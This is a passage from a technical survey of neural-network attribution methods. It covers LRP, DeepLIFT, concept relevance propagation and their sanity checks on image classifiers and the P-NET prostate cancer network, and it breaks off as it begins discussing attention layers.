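$$r_l^{+} = (W^{+})^{\top} r_{l+1}^{+} + (W^{-})^{\top} r_{l+1}^{-} ,$$

where $W^+$ and $W^-$ hold the positive and negative weights. The exchange between the streams means that the calculation as a whole is not a chain of non-negative matrices, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

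Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the exchange between DeepLIFT's positive and negative streams. In their ablated version, the positive stream uses only positive weights and the negative stream only negative ones. The positive stream is then a chain of non-negative matrices. The negative stream is too if its layers are grouped in pairs, because the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries. The ablated version converged about as fast as z-plus.

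This is good evidence that the mixing protects DeepLIFT, since removing the mixing was the only change. The alpha-beta results show, however, that having some negative scores doesn't always make a rule safe.

### Mixing the rules helps only partly

Sixt and colleagues also tested a composite rule that used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and alpha-beta in the convolutional ones, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$. On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, the heatmaps did change when they randomized the weights. The cosine similarity stayed low through the fully connected layers and began to rise in the convolutional layers, where the alpha-beta rule applied.

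The heatmaps changed only coarsely, because the upper layers could change how much each region of the picture counted but not which details stood out within it. A channel in the top convolutional layer can therefore get a properly class-specific score. In lower layers, the class mainly affects where in the picture the relevance lies, and the channels at a given position divide it in nearly the same proportions for every class.

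ResNet-50 gains less from the mixture. It averages over the whole image just before its single fully connected layer, so the backward pass gives every position the same starting vector. As the pass continues through the convolutional layers, it loses the information about the class across the entire image.

Contrastive versions of LRP subtract an explanation of the other classes from the explanation of the chosen class. The heatmaps then differ between classes, but Sixt and colleagues found that the convergence remains. In the two-unit example, subtracting class B's scores from class A's after four layers leaves $0.0081$ and $-0.0081$, which look substantial only after rescaling.

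### Objections to the check

The most detailed reply, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), came from a group that includes several of LRP's inventors. It starts from the observation that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do poorly in randomization tests but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in tests that cover up parts of the picture. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the group replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in turn with blurred copies and measured how far the network's confidence fell.

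They gave two reasons for the mismatch. One is that the check gives noise high scores. Two heatmaps of unrelated random numbers have almost no similarity, so a method that produced pure noise would get an excellent score while explaining nothing. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, which helps them pass the check.

The other reason is that randomizing the top layers of a network changes less than one might expect. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of a picture, the layers above them can't either, so a correct explanation should give that part a score of zero both before and after randomization. When Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 from its twelfth layer upward, a lake surface and a patch of grass correctly stayed irrelevant.

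Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed a neuron through random weights, and the activations in one group are ten times those in the other. A theorem in the same paper shows that when the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of matching it. That chance rises to 25% if the weaker group has a hundred times as many units as the stronger one.

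Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. After the group randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes still correlated with their original values, so a completely different explanation would have been wrong. The LRP explanation hardly changed, because most of the relevance went through the skip connection.

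Binder and colleagues accept that changing the parameters should change the explanation. They conclude that the check can show whether randomization has any effect, but that researchers shouldn't use it to rank methods that pass. They also cite others with similar concerns. Sundararajan and Taly found that integrated gradients passes the check when the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. Yona and Greenfeld attributed some failures to the choice of task, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that a method's performance can depend on the model and the task.

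These objections are sound, but they don't answer the case against z-plus, because they apply only to comparisons of a trained network with a randomized one. The theorem, which involves no such comparison, states that in a long enough non-negative chain, the relative scores at the bottom stop depending on the relevance at the top. The cosine measure and the comparison of two classes also use the trained weights unchanged, so preserved activations can't explain why z-plus gives nearly the same scores for a cat and a spaniel.

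The good results on covered-up pictures don't contradict this either, because hiding the only object in a photograph lowers the network's confidence whether or not the heatmap was specific to the class. For hidden units, the safest version of the test is probably to explain two classes on the same unmodified network and compare the scores layer by layer, which also takes the least computation.

Under the theorem, z-plus still depends on the lower layers, because their weights determine the direction to which the scores converge. The theorem doesn't show that a rule outside its scope uses the upper layers correctly, since random scores would also have a low cosine similarity.

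### Current rules on fully randomized networks

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeats the check with current software and several rules that the 2020 study didn't cover. For 565 test images, it reports the rank correlation, ignoring sign, between the heatmaps from before and after every convolutional and linear layer is re-initialized. It includes ViT-B/16, an image classifier built from attention layers, as well as VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

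| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.003 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.216 | 0.224 | – |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.341 | 0.250 | 0.165 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 0.092 | 0.254 | 0.027 |
| LRP, alpha 2 and beta 1 | 0.299 | 0.217 | 0.454 |

This table does not reliably rank the rules by how well they use the upper layers. On VGG-16, the epsilon rule keeps more similarity than alpha-beta, even though epsilon is close to LRP-0 when $\varepsilon$ is small, and LRP-0 passed the earlier tests. Full randomization also randomizes the lower layers, which determine the direction of a converged z-plus or alpha-beta heatmap, so a rule can look sensitive to the weights even if it ignores everything near the output.

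Some of the remaining similarity probably comes from the input image. Methods that multiply a gradient by the pixel values use the same pixels before and after randomization, and ignoring the signs of the attributions makes this shared factor easier to see. The plain gradient isn't multiplied by the pixel values, and its correlation on VGG-16 is close to zero. On ViT-B/16, part of the attention mechanism also kept its trained weights, so the high value for alpha-beta is harder to interpret.

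*Playing the Network Backward* also compares the routes that relevance takes from the output to the input. Under the alpha-beta rule, these routes diverged as soon as the top layer's weights were randomized, even for images whose heatmaps stayed similar. The paper doesn't treat this divergence as a defense of the heatmaps. The two-unit example shows how the routes can differ while the heatmaps stay similar. Relevance for the two classes starts from different units, but after a few layers it has mixed so thoroughly that the final shares are almost equal.

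The choice of similarity measure can change which attribution method appears more sensitive to randomized layers. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) re-initialized only the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the new heatmaps with the originals. The signed rank correlation was 0.274 for DeepLIFT and between 0.999 and 1.000 for a new LRP variant, so DeepLIFT looked more sensitive to the change. By SSIM, DeepLIFT looked less sensitive, with a similarity of 0.716 against 0.45 to 0.56 for the new variant.

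Large numbers of scores near zero can inflate rank correlation, so *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which describes a tool for explaining graph-based models of the Earth system, uses Pearson correlation instead. The same problem could easily arise in a hidden layer with many inactive ReLU units, which get a relevance of zero whichever class one explains.

The new variant in *Hidden Monotonicity* is a striking case because it uses almost exactly LRP-0, the rule that passed in 2020. What changed was the network. Zimmermann and Loho rewrote VGG-16 as the difference between two networks with only non-negative weights, using the identity

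$$\max(0,\, a - b) = \max(a, b) - b .$$

The rewritten network computes the same function. But LRP-0 and z-plus are the same rule when no contribution is negative, and the rule's matrices again form a chain of non-negative matrices. Zimmermann and Loho attribute the insensitivity to the non-negative weights, as the theorem would suggest. A rule whose attributions depend on the upper layers in one network can therefore be insensitive to those layers in another network that gives identical outputs.

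## Channels of an image classifier: tracing relevance through one hidden unit

A pixel heatmap sums the relevance that arrives through every channel of the network. For photographs of birds, it nearly always highlights the head or upper body, whatever the species. It doesn't show whether the network used eye colour, beak shape or feather texture. LRP's scores for hidden units are more detailed, and summing a channel's scores over all positions gives the channel's relevance.

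*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proposed concept relevance propagation (CRP), which traces that relevance back to the input. The user picks one or more channels in a hidden layer, sets the relevance of all the other channels in that layer to zero, and continues the backward pass. The resulting heatmap shows which pixels supplied the relevance of the chosen channels.

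### The masked step

Let $m_j$ be 1 if unit $j$ belongs to a chosen channel and 0 if it doesn't. With LRP-0, the step down from the masked layer is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, m_j R_j ,$$

and other LRP rules only change the fraction. Ordinary LRP already does this at the output, where it starts from one class's logit and ignores the rest. If the user picks two channels in the same layer, the heatmap includes relevance that passed through either one. If the user picks one channel in each of two layers, it includes only relevance that passed through both.

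As an example, take a row of three pixels, $x = (1, 2, 1)$, and two filters that each look at two neighbouring pixels. Channel A adds the two pixels, and channel B subtracts the left one from the right one. Each filter has two positions:

$$A = (x_1 + x_2,\; x_2 + x_3) = (3, 3),\qquad B = \big(\max(0, x_2 - x_1),\; \max(0, x_3 - x_2)\big) = (1, 0).$$

If the output is $A_1 + A_2 - 2B_1 - 2B_2 = 4$, LRP-0 gives channel A a relevance of 6 and channel B a relevance of $-2$. Continuing to the pixels gives:

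| Channels kept | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Both (ordinary LRP) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The ordinary heatmap is blank at the middle pixel, although both channels depend on that pixel more than on any other.

The choice of rule changes these maps. Achtibat and colleagues used epsilon in the fully connected layers and z-plus in the convolutional ones, except for the first layer, where a "flat" rule divides each unit's relevance equally among its inputs. If z-plus replaces LRP-0 below the two channels, all of B's relevance of $-2$ goes to the middle pixel, and the map no longer shows that pixel 1 suppresses B. Z-plus never flips the sign of relevance as it passes it down, so it can't reveal the parts of a picture that suppress a channel. Using z-plus above the channel also makes the channel's score depend less on the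 class.

CRP can also stop at the next hidden layer down and add up the relevance that each channel there receives. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a VGG-16 channel that Achtibat and colleagues call "animal on branch" passed part of its relevance to channels for horizontal pieces of wood and part to channels for colourful feathers. Tracing each of those channels further takes a separate backward pass.

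The method also works on data other than images. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies it to a network that takes DNA sequences as input, masking all but one filter to find the bases that contribute to that filter's relevance for a particular cell type.

### Splitting conductance by pixel

Conductance can also be broken down by pixel, because its original formula is a sum over inputs. Adding up each pixel's term over a channel's units gives a pixel map for the channel. Dhamdhere and colleagues drew such maps for their Inception network and found filters that mattered for pictures with different labels. One early filter picked out glare, and a later one picked out red regions.

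An ordinary gradient pass, masked at the chosen channel, gives the integrand at one point on the path. In a ReLU network, CRP with LRP-0 does the same calculation, but only at the final input and with a reference of zero. The two methods therefore agree exactly in the three-pixel example, which has no biases.

LRP-0 and conductance give different pixel maps once channel B has a threshold. If both of its units subtract 0.5 before the ReLU, then $B_1 = 0.5$ and the output is 5. Channel B now has a relevance of $-1$, but its LRP-0 pixel map is still $(2, -4, 0)$, which sums to $-2$. LRP-0 assigns the remaining $+1$ to the bias. On the path from a black image, $B_1$ switches on only at the halfway point, so conductance counts its gradient for half the path and gives $(1, -2, 0)$, which sums to the channel's relevance of $-1$.

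Achtibat and colleagues suggest measuring a channel's importance by adding up the values in its pixel map, reasoning that relevance is conserved. Biases can make this sum wrong, so reading the score at the channel itself is safer.

CRP takes much less compute than conductance because it uses one masked pass per channel instead of one per channel at every integration step. On a single graphics card, CRP maps for all 512 channels of one VGG-16 layer took 8 to 12 seconds.

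### Choosing example images by relevance

A heatmap shows where a channel found something but not what it responds to. The usual way to find out is to collect the images that activate the channel most. Relevance maximization, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced together with CRP, ranks images by the channel's relevance instead:

$$T(x) = \sum_{i} R_i(x) \quad\text{or}\quad T(x) = \max_i R_i(x),$$

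where $i$ runs over the channel's positions.

The two rankings differ because a channel's activation depends only on the layers below it, while its relevance also depends on the layers above. Suppose a channel $a$ feeds the output $\max(0, a - b)$. One image gives $a = 10$ and $b = 12$, and another gives $a = 3$ and $b = 1$. The first image ranks higher by activation, but its output is zero, so $a$ has no relevance there. In the second image, LRP-0 gives $a$ a relevance of 3.

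The two sets differed widely for one VGG-16 channel. Of the ten classes that activated it most on average, eight were vehicles and the other two were bananas and artichokes. The top three classes by relevance were alligator, limousine and crocodile. The network apparently used the channel's response to coarse patterns to detect reptile scales, and bananas and artichokes happened to look similar. The channel held 5.1% of the layer's total absolute relevance in the top image by relevance, an alligator, where it ranked second, and 0.8% in the top image by activation, an ambulance, where it ranked 27th.

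Relevance maximization is also biased: it tends to select images that the network classifies with confidence, because LRP starts from the size of the output. A channel that supplies 5% of a logit of 20 scores 1, while one that supplies 8% of a logit of 10 scores 0.8. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) formalizes this by calling the maximized quantity a joint relevance, as opposed to one conditional on the output. Achtibat and colleagues see the preference for confidently classified images as an advantage when the images are like the training data, but they rescale the scores within each layer when they add images from another dataset.

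### A watermark on pictures of safes

In one ImageNet photograph of a safe, the LRP heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle that contained a watermark. To find the channels responsible in a middle layer of a VGG-16 with batch normalization, Achtibat and colleagues summed each channel's CRP map over that band. The images that activated these channels most showed thin white lines, such as whiskers and spider webs. The images in which the channels had the highest relevance mostly showed written characters, which suggested that the network was using the watermark as a clue. Researchers call such a clue a Clever Hans feature, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

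To check how much the clue mattered, the researchers set the 20 most relevant channels in the band to zero one after another and recorded the network's confidence in the four leading classes. The channels helped the network recognise the safe but weren't decisive, so it must also have used other features of the picture.

They then searched the dataset for other images in which one of these channels, 361, had high relevance. They found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. But the network also used the channel to detect a puma's whiskers and spider webs, where thin white lines are a legitimate clue. Deleting the channel could therefore make the network worse at recognizing pumas and spider webs, so the researchers suggest correcting only the classes affected by the watermarks.

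In a similar test on a picture labelled "swimming trunks", the five most relevant channels responded to skin, hair, the upper body and water, but none responded to the trunks. Switching off the skin channels reduced the network's confidence quickly.

In a third case, the network classified skin lesions, and many of its training pictures contained colourful band-aids. The researchers copied the hidden activations of a band-aid into 160 pictures without one. On average, this raised the score for harmless moles more than the score for any other class. Replacing the band-aid with ordinary skin in 25 other pictures lowered the score for harmless moles. These results are good evidence that band-aids affected the diagnosis, but they don't isolate the effect of the channel CRP had identified, because the copying replaced every channel at the band-aid's position.

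### How many channels matter

The wider test used 250 random photographs and the 512 channels of VGG-16's last convolutional layer. Achtibat and colleagues set channels to zero in order of relevance, using only predictions to which the network gave a probability above 50%.

| Level | Channels needed to cover this share of the supporting relevance | Channels removed before confidence fell by this much |
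|---|---|---|
| 85% | 58 | 14 |
| 90% | 74 | 16 |
| 95% | 100 | 20 |

A few channels thus had far more effect together than their share of the relevance would suggest. When the researchers removed the lowest-ranked channels first, they could remove 508 before confidence dropped below 15% of its original value. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the lowest-ranked channels have negative scores, and removing evidence against a class helps offset the later loss of evidence for it. The test also didn't compare LRP with another ranking, so it doesn't show that LRP finds the important channels better than gradient times activation would.

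In a ResNet-34, skip connections let much of the relevance bypass a layer. One convolutional layer received only about 0.6% of the relevance, and when the researchers switched off every channel in that layer, the network kept more than 80% of its confidence on average.

### Do the explanations help people?

Achtibat and colleagues also ran a user study with 125 people recruited online, 25 for each of five explanation methods. They trained one VGG-16 to rely on a black border around the picture and another to ignore it. Cropping the border lowered the first network's logit by 31% on average and the second's by 0.3%. Each participant saw 14 explanations and judged whether the border had affected the prediction, so guessing would be right about half the time.

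| Explanation | Correct answers | Participants' confidence | Rated clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

The people who saw integrated gradients were the most confident but did little better than chance. CRP gave by far the best results, although participants found it the least clear.

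The comparison wasn't quite fair, however, because the CRP display included a short text label for each channel, while the other groups saw only a heatmap. The labels, which a captioning program had suggested and the researchers had edited where necessary, may account for some of the gain. Participants also knew in advance which flaw to look for, and finding a known flaw is easier than discovering an unknown one.

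### What a channel's heatmap leaves open

A high score means the rule assigned the channel a large share of the output, and the heatmap shows where that share came from. Neither the score nor the heatmap establishes that the channel encodes one concept a person would recognise. "Animal on branch" is the researchers' interpretation of some example images, and the channel that responded to both cars and reptile scales has no obvious single name. For a photograph of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels pointed to the animal's face, but Achtibat and colleagues couldn't tell what each one detected there.

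One channel can also carry evidence from several parts of an object. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) splits each channel's relevance between regions of the image. Typically, three of the ten leading channels for an animal's head were also among the ten leading channels for its body.

Conversely, several channels may seem to share a concept. Achtibat and colleagues found a group of channels that all responded to buttons. For a picture of a remote control, the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. Merging these channels because they are active together would mix evidence for a class with evidence against it.

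For this reason it makes sense to measure importance and interpretability separately. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses CRP to measure a neuron's importance and a "clarity" score to measure how easy the neuron is to interpret.

### Correcting and pruning models

Checking photographs one at a time for spurious features is slow. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a faster approach that groups images by the relevance of the hidden units, so that predictions based on unusual features form separate clusters. One version takes each channel's highest relevance in an image and fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to these values. A person still has to look at the unusual clusters, because a rare but valid feature can look just like a spurious one.

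Pruning requires less interpretation, since a channel can be identified as useless without understanding what it detects. *Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019) uses LRP scores to choose which filters to prune. It adds up each filter's relevance over a small set of images, removes the lowest 5% of filters, recalculates the scores and repeats.

Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025), in *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs*, found a flaw in this loop. If two classes each have a logit of 10, and each depends on a filter that supplies 20% of it, both filters score 2. If a round of pruning then reduces one class's logit to 4, its filter scores only 0.8 and is more likely to be pruned in the next round, which weakens the class further. This happens because LRP conserves relevance, so a class with a smaller output has less relevance to distribute among its filters.

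Their remedy tracks the harmonic mean of the class accuracies, which falls sharply when one class does badly. Two classes at 90% have a harmonic mean of 90%, but classes at 100% and 0% have a harmonic mean of zero. When the mean drops, the program halves the number of filters it removes at a time. If removing even one filter lowers the mean, the program tries up to ten low-scoring candidates and removes the one that leaves the highest mean.

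Yasui and colleagues tested this on VGG16 without retraining, using a few dozen images from randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The area under the curve of accuracy against pruning rate was about 15% larger than with earlier LRP-based pruning. Both methods calculated relevance the same way, so the gain came from checking the scores against measured accuracy.

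## Genes and pathways in a prostate cancer network scored with DeepLIFT

In *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) built P-NET, a network that tells metastatic prostate cancers from primary ones. Each hidden unit stands for a gene, a pathway (a set of genes that work together on some task in the cell) or a broader biological process. The units therefore have names before training, whereas people name an image classifier's channels only after training, by looking at example pictures. The researchers used a unit's DeepLIFT score as a measure of how much its gene or pathway matters.

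The connections follow Reactome, a public database of pathways. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if Reactome links $i$ to $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The activation of unit $j$ is then

$$h_j = \tanh\Big(b_j + \sum_i M_{ij}\,w_{ij}\,x_i\Big).$$

This leaves about 71,000 weights, while a fully connected network with the same units would have more than 270 million. Each gene unit has three inputs, which record whether the tumour has a mutation in the gene, extra copies of it or missing copies. The five layers above the 9,229 genes contain about 3,000 pathways in total.

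The data came from 1,013 tumours, of which 680 were primary and 333 had become resistant to hormone treatment. On held-out tumours, P-NET reached an AUC of 0.93, meaning it had a 93% chance of ranking a random metastatic tumour above a random primary one. In two other groups of patients, it correctly classified 73% of the primary tumours and 80% of the metastatic ones.

### From single patients to a ranking

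Elmarakeby and colleagues used DeepLIFT's Rescale rule to compute a score $C_i^s$ for every unit $i$ and every test patient $s$. Rescale suits this network better than the plain gradient because a tanh unit's gradient approaches zero as its activation approaches $1$ or $-1$.

P-NET's design complicates conservation because each hidden layer has its own output unit, and the final prediction is the average of these outputs. The output attached to the gene layer bypasses all the pathways, so the scores in a pathway layer can add up to the change in an output above that layer, but not to the change in the averaged prediction.

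To get one score per unit, the researchers added up the scores over the 204 test patients and dropped the sign:

$$C_i = \Big|\sum_s C_i^s\Big| .$$

When scores are summed over patients, a unit that scores $+0.5$ in 100 patients and $-0.5$ in another 100 gets a total of 0, while one that scores $+0.01$ in all 200 gets 2. The total also depends on how common an alteration is. If the reference is a tumour with no alterations, a gene scores zero in every patient where it is unaltered, so a rare alteration with a large effect can rank below a common one with a small effect.

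The last step corrects for connectivity, since some genes belong to far more pathways than others. A unit's degree $d_i$ is its number of incoming and outgoing connections. If $d_i$ exceeds the mean by more than five standard deviations, the score becomes $C_i/d_i$; otherwise it stays the same. The mean and standard deviation come from the unit's own layer, according to the documentation in csbg's *pnet_robustness*, the code for a later reliability study.

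This rule changes scores abruptly at the threshold. If the mean and the standard deviation are both 20, the threshold is 120. A unit with 119 connections and a score of 12 keeps its score, but with 121 connections its score would drop to 0.1. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, used a gentler correction for BINN, a similar network for protein data. They adjusted each unit's score by the logarithm of the number of units in its reachable part of the network. The logarithm of 1,000 is only three times that of 10, so highly connected units lose much less.

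### MDM4 in the laboratory

P-NET's highest-ranked genes included AR, PTEN, RB1 and TP53, all known to drive prostate cancer. AR's score came mainly from extra copies, PTEN's from deletions and TP53's from mutations. MDM4, FGFR1, NOTCH1 and PDGFA also ranked high, which was less expected. Among the pathways, cell cycle checkpoints and regulation by TP53 ranked high.

Elmarakeby and colleagues followed up on MDM4, whose protein blocks the tumour suppressor p53, the product of TP53. They checked an earlier screen that overexpressed 17,255 gene sequences in prostate cancer cells and found that extra MDM4 made the cells resistant to the hormone drug enzalutamide. When they disabled MDM4 in four cell lines, the cells multiplied significantly less ($p < 0.0001$). A drug that inhibits MDM4 worked better on cells with intact TP53 than on cells with a mutated copy, as expected if MDM4 acts through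 p53. The drug also inhibits the related protein MDM2, so this result is less specific to MDM4.

These experiments are good evidence that MDM4 matters to prostate cancer cells, and they show that the ranking can suggest useful experiments. They don't test the DeepLIFT score itself, which is meant to measure how much the MDM4 unit contributes to the network's output. Even if MDM4 had turned out to be harmless, the score might still have been correct, because the network could have been using MDM4 as a sign of something else. Ablating the MDM4 unit in the network would test the score directly. Testing the ranking as a guide to biology would also require running the same experiments on low-ranked genes.

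MDM4 also stands out without a neural network. A simple chi-squared test shows that high amplification of the gene was much more common in resistant tumours than in primary ones. But extra copies usually cover a stretch of chromosome with many genes, and the network's wiring may have helped to distinguish MDM4 from its neighbours. Elmarakeby and colleagues attribute its higher score partly to its place in the pathways. For another gene, EIF3E, they suggest that the wiring may explain most of the score.

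Finding known cancer genes is weaker evidence that a model is biologically plausible than it seems. Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer*, warn that researchers often present the rediscovery of known relations as such evidence. Caranzano and colleagues found that a network can rank known cancer genes highly even when its pathway connections are random. In DeepKEGG, a network that predicts whether cancer will return, 21 of the 100 top-ranked features were known tumour genes. After they replaced its pathway connections with random ones, the number was 20.

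Simulated data give a clearer test because the right answer is known. In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* (2025), members of the P-NET team made one gene predictive and checked where it ranked. The gene came first in every model that predicted better than chance, but the ranking was uninformative in models near chance. Even when the chosen gene had no effect, it ranked higher the more often it was altered.

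### Fifty training runs

P-NET's published ranking came from a single training run, which started from random weights. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times on the same data with different random seeds. The new networks predicted about as well as the original. Many units kept similar scores, but a considerable number didn't. In each of the top two layers, the unit that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the retrained ones.

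P-NET's scores varied less between runs than those of DTox, a network of the same type that predicts whether chemicals are toxic. Correlations between the scores from different DTox runs ranged from $0.98$ to $-0.98$, so two runs could rank the units in nearly opposite orders. Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 biology-based networks and found only one whose developers had trained it repeatedly. They recommend averaging the scores over many runs.

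Gene rankings still vary between runs in the P-NET team's new version. Glettig, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework*, replaced DeepLIFT with integrated gradients and an extension for hidden neurons, methods in the same family as conductance. They compared the 20 top-ranked genes from each pair of runs by dividing the number of genes on both lists by the number on either, so two lists that share 10 genes score $10/30$, or one third. P-NET was more stable than a fully connected network but far less stable than random forests and support vector machines, two older kinds of model.

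Scores for P-NET's pathways varied less between runs than scores for the corresponding units in a randomly wired network. This suggests that using real pathways helps make the network's important units more consistent across runs. But if the random wiring also changed between runs, the comparison would favour P-NET even if real pathways had no such effect, because each unit in the random network would have had different inputs each time.

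### Scores without a signal

A score can be stable and still carry little information about cancer. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on two kinds of control data. In the first, they gave every gene a mutation and extra copies in all the metastatic tumours and left every gene normal in the primary ones, so every gene predicted the outcome perfectly. In the second, they kept the real inputs but assigned the labels "primary" and "metastatic" at random.

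| Training data | AUC | Correlation with the scores from real data |
|---|---|---|
| Every gene predicts perfectly | close to 1 | 0.25 |
| Real inputs, shuffled labels | close to 0.5 | 0.48 |

With both kinds of data, some units consistently scored much higher than others across about 50 runs. When every gene is equally informative, only the network's wiring can produce such differences. With shuffled labels, the differences can't come from chance patterns in one particular shuffle, because csbg's code reshuffles the labels before each run.

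Esser-Skala and Fortelny attribute both results to bias from the network's wiring. Shuffling the labels, however, leaves the real inputs unchanged, and some genes are altered much more often than others. In the simulations, frequent alteration raised a gene's rank even when there was nothing to learn. This may be why the scores from shuffled labels resemble the real ones more closely.

All these scores included P-NET's correction for degree, but they still correlated strongly with reachability and betweenness, two measures of a unit's position in the whole network. Reachability is the number of units whose signals can reach the unit, and betweenness reflects how many shortest paths run through it. Degree counts only direct neighbours, so a pathway with two incoming connections has a low degree even if each connection carries signals from hundreds of genes. The correction also does not change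 the scores of units below its high threshold.

As a better correction, Esser-Skala and Fortelny put the real and shuffled-label scores on a common scale, averaged each over the runs and subtracted the shuffled-label average from the real one. AR and MDM4 kept clearly positive scores, while the score for TP53 became negative. They concluded that TP53 had ranked high because of the network's wiring. Another possibility is that TP53 is mutated so often that a network can use it to memorise random labels. A negative difference doesn't show that the trained network ignores TP53, or that the gene is unimportant in prostate cancer.

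They also trained P-NET to predict metastasis in lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer. The original scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.83 between cancers, and the corrected scores at $-0.02$ to $0.47$. The correction removed much of the similarity between the rankings. Some of that similarity may have been biological, since different cancers share some driver genes.

### Does the real wiring matter?

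Two teams rewired P-NET at random and reached different conclusions. Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023), in *Reusability report*, reproduced the published performance with both the original code and a new version, using 30 random seeds. When they permuted the connections without changing their number, the network predicted significantly worse. Caranzano and colleagues found no significant difference. Their average AUC was 0.899 with the real connections and 0.887 to 0.896 with three kinds of random ones.

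Differences in test design may explain the disagreement. Pedersen and colleagues tested all their networks on the same 102 patients and varied only the starting weights, so the scores varied little and a small difference was easier to detect. Caranzano and colleagues split the patients into new training and test sets for each of 20 runs, which better tests whether a difference would hold for other patients. The real wiring also had the highest average in Caranzano and colleagues' test, so it may bring a small benefit.

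Both comparisons measure predictive performance, so neither shows whether the hidden scores are right. But if a network with scrambled pathways predicts almost as well, good predictions are no evidence that the unit labelled "cell cycle checkpoints" computes anything specific to cell cycle checkpoints.

### Testing whether a score is significant

Researchers have since proposed ways to attach p-values to the scores. Glettig and colleagues divide a unit's mean score over many runs by its standard deviation and compare the result with those of the other units in its layer. They applied this to a version of P-NET that predicts whether a cancer cell has a TP53 mutation. The top gene was MDM2, a well-known regulator of p53, with a ratio of 5.88 and a p-value of about $10^{-24}$.

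This test favours consistency across runs, so it can't remove bias caused by the wiring, because that bias is just as consistent. The significant pathways include "Trafficking of AMPA receptors" ($p \approx 0.0001$), which concerns signalling between nerve cells and has no obvious link to TP53. The p-values also seem to be based on the assumption that the ratios in a layer follow a bell curve, but P-NET's ratios have a long tail, which makes extreme values look more significant than they are.

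Goo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical testing for uncertainty of P-NET by DeepLIFT*, use permutation tests instead, one that permutes the labels and one that permutes the genes. They report that the significant pathways have known links to metastasis. In a standard label permutation test, one retrains the network on $B$ sets of shuffled labels and counts how often the unit's score is at least as high as its real score:

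$$p_i = \frac{1 + \#\{b : C_i^{(b)} \ge C_i\}}{B + 1}.$$

This test compares each unit's score with the scores the same unit gets in networks retrained on shuffled data, so a well-connected unit needs a higher score to stand out. Fifty shuffles can't give a p-value below $1/51$, or about 0.02. Testing 9,229 genes with the strictest correction for multiple comparisons would take about 185,000 shuffles, each requiring a retrained network. Less strict corrections need fewer, but 50 shuffles are enough only for a rough comparison.

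### What conductance could fix

Conductance can help only with errors the attribution rule makes in dividing up the output of one particular trained network. It would give different scores from Rescale where P-NET's tanh units saturate at different points along the path. It is not yet known whether those scores would be more accurate, but ablating P-NET's units could answer this.

Conductance can't remove instability that comes from training. Suppose two neighbouring genes always gain copies together, and the output is $w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2$. Any weights that add up to 1 give the same predictions. One run may end with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another with 0.2 and 0.8. DeepLIFT, conductance and ablation would all reflect these different weights, and their scores would be correct for each trained network. Averaging over runs makes the result steadier, but we still can't tell from the data which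 of the two genes matters.

Attribution methods can't remove bias from the wiring. Suppose four equally informative genes each add 1 to the output. Three of them feed pathway A and one feeds pathway B, and the output is $A + B$. Every method gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1, and resetting the units confirms both scores. The scores describe the network correctly, but they don't show that pathway A matters three times as much in the disease. *FR-BINN* (2025), another disease classifier wired by pathways, includes conductance among its scores and needs repeated training and shuffled-label controls as much as P-NET does.

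## One attention layer: products, softmax and normalization

P-NET and the image classifiers consist almost entirely of weighted sums, each followed by a function of one number. Nearly all language models are transformers, whose attention layers also multiply activations by each other.

An attention layer moves information between the tokens of a text, which are words or pieces of words. At every position $i$, ordinary weighted sums turn the activations into three vectors, called the query, the key $k_i$ and the value $v_i$. To update one position, the layer compares that position's query $q$ with every key, turns the resulting scores $a_i$ into weights $s_i$ with a softmax, and averages the values with those weights:

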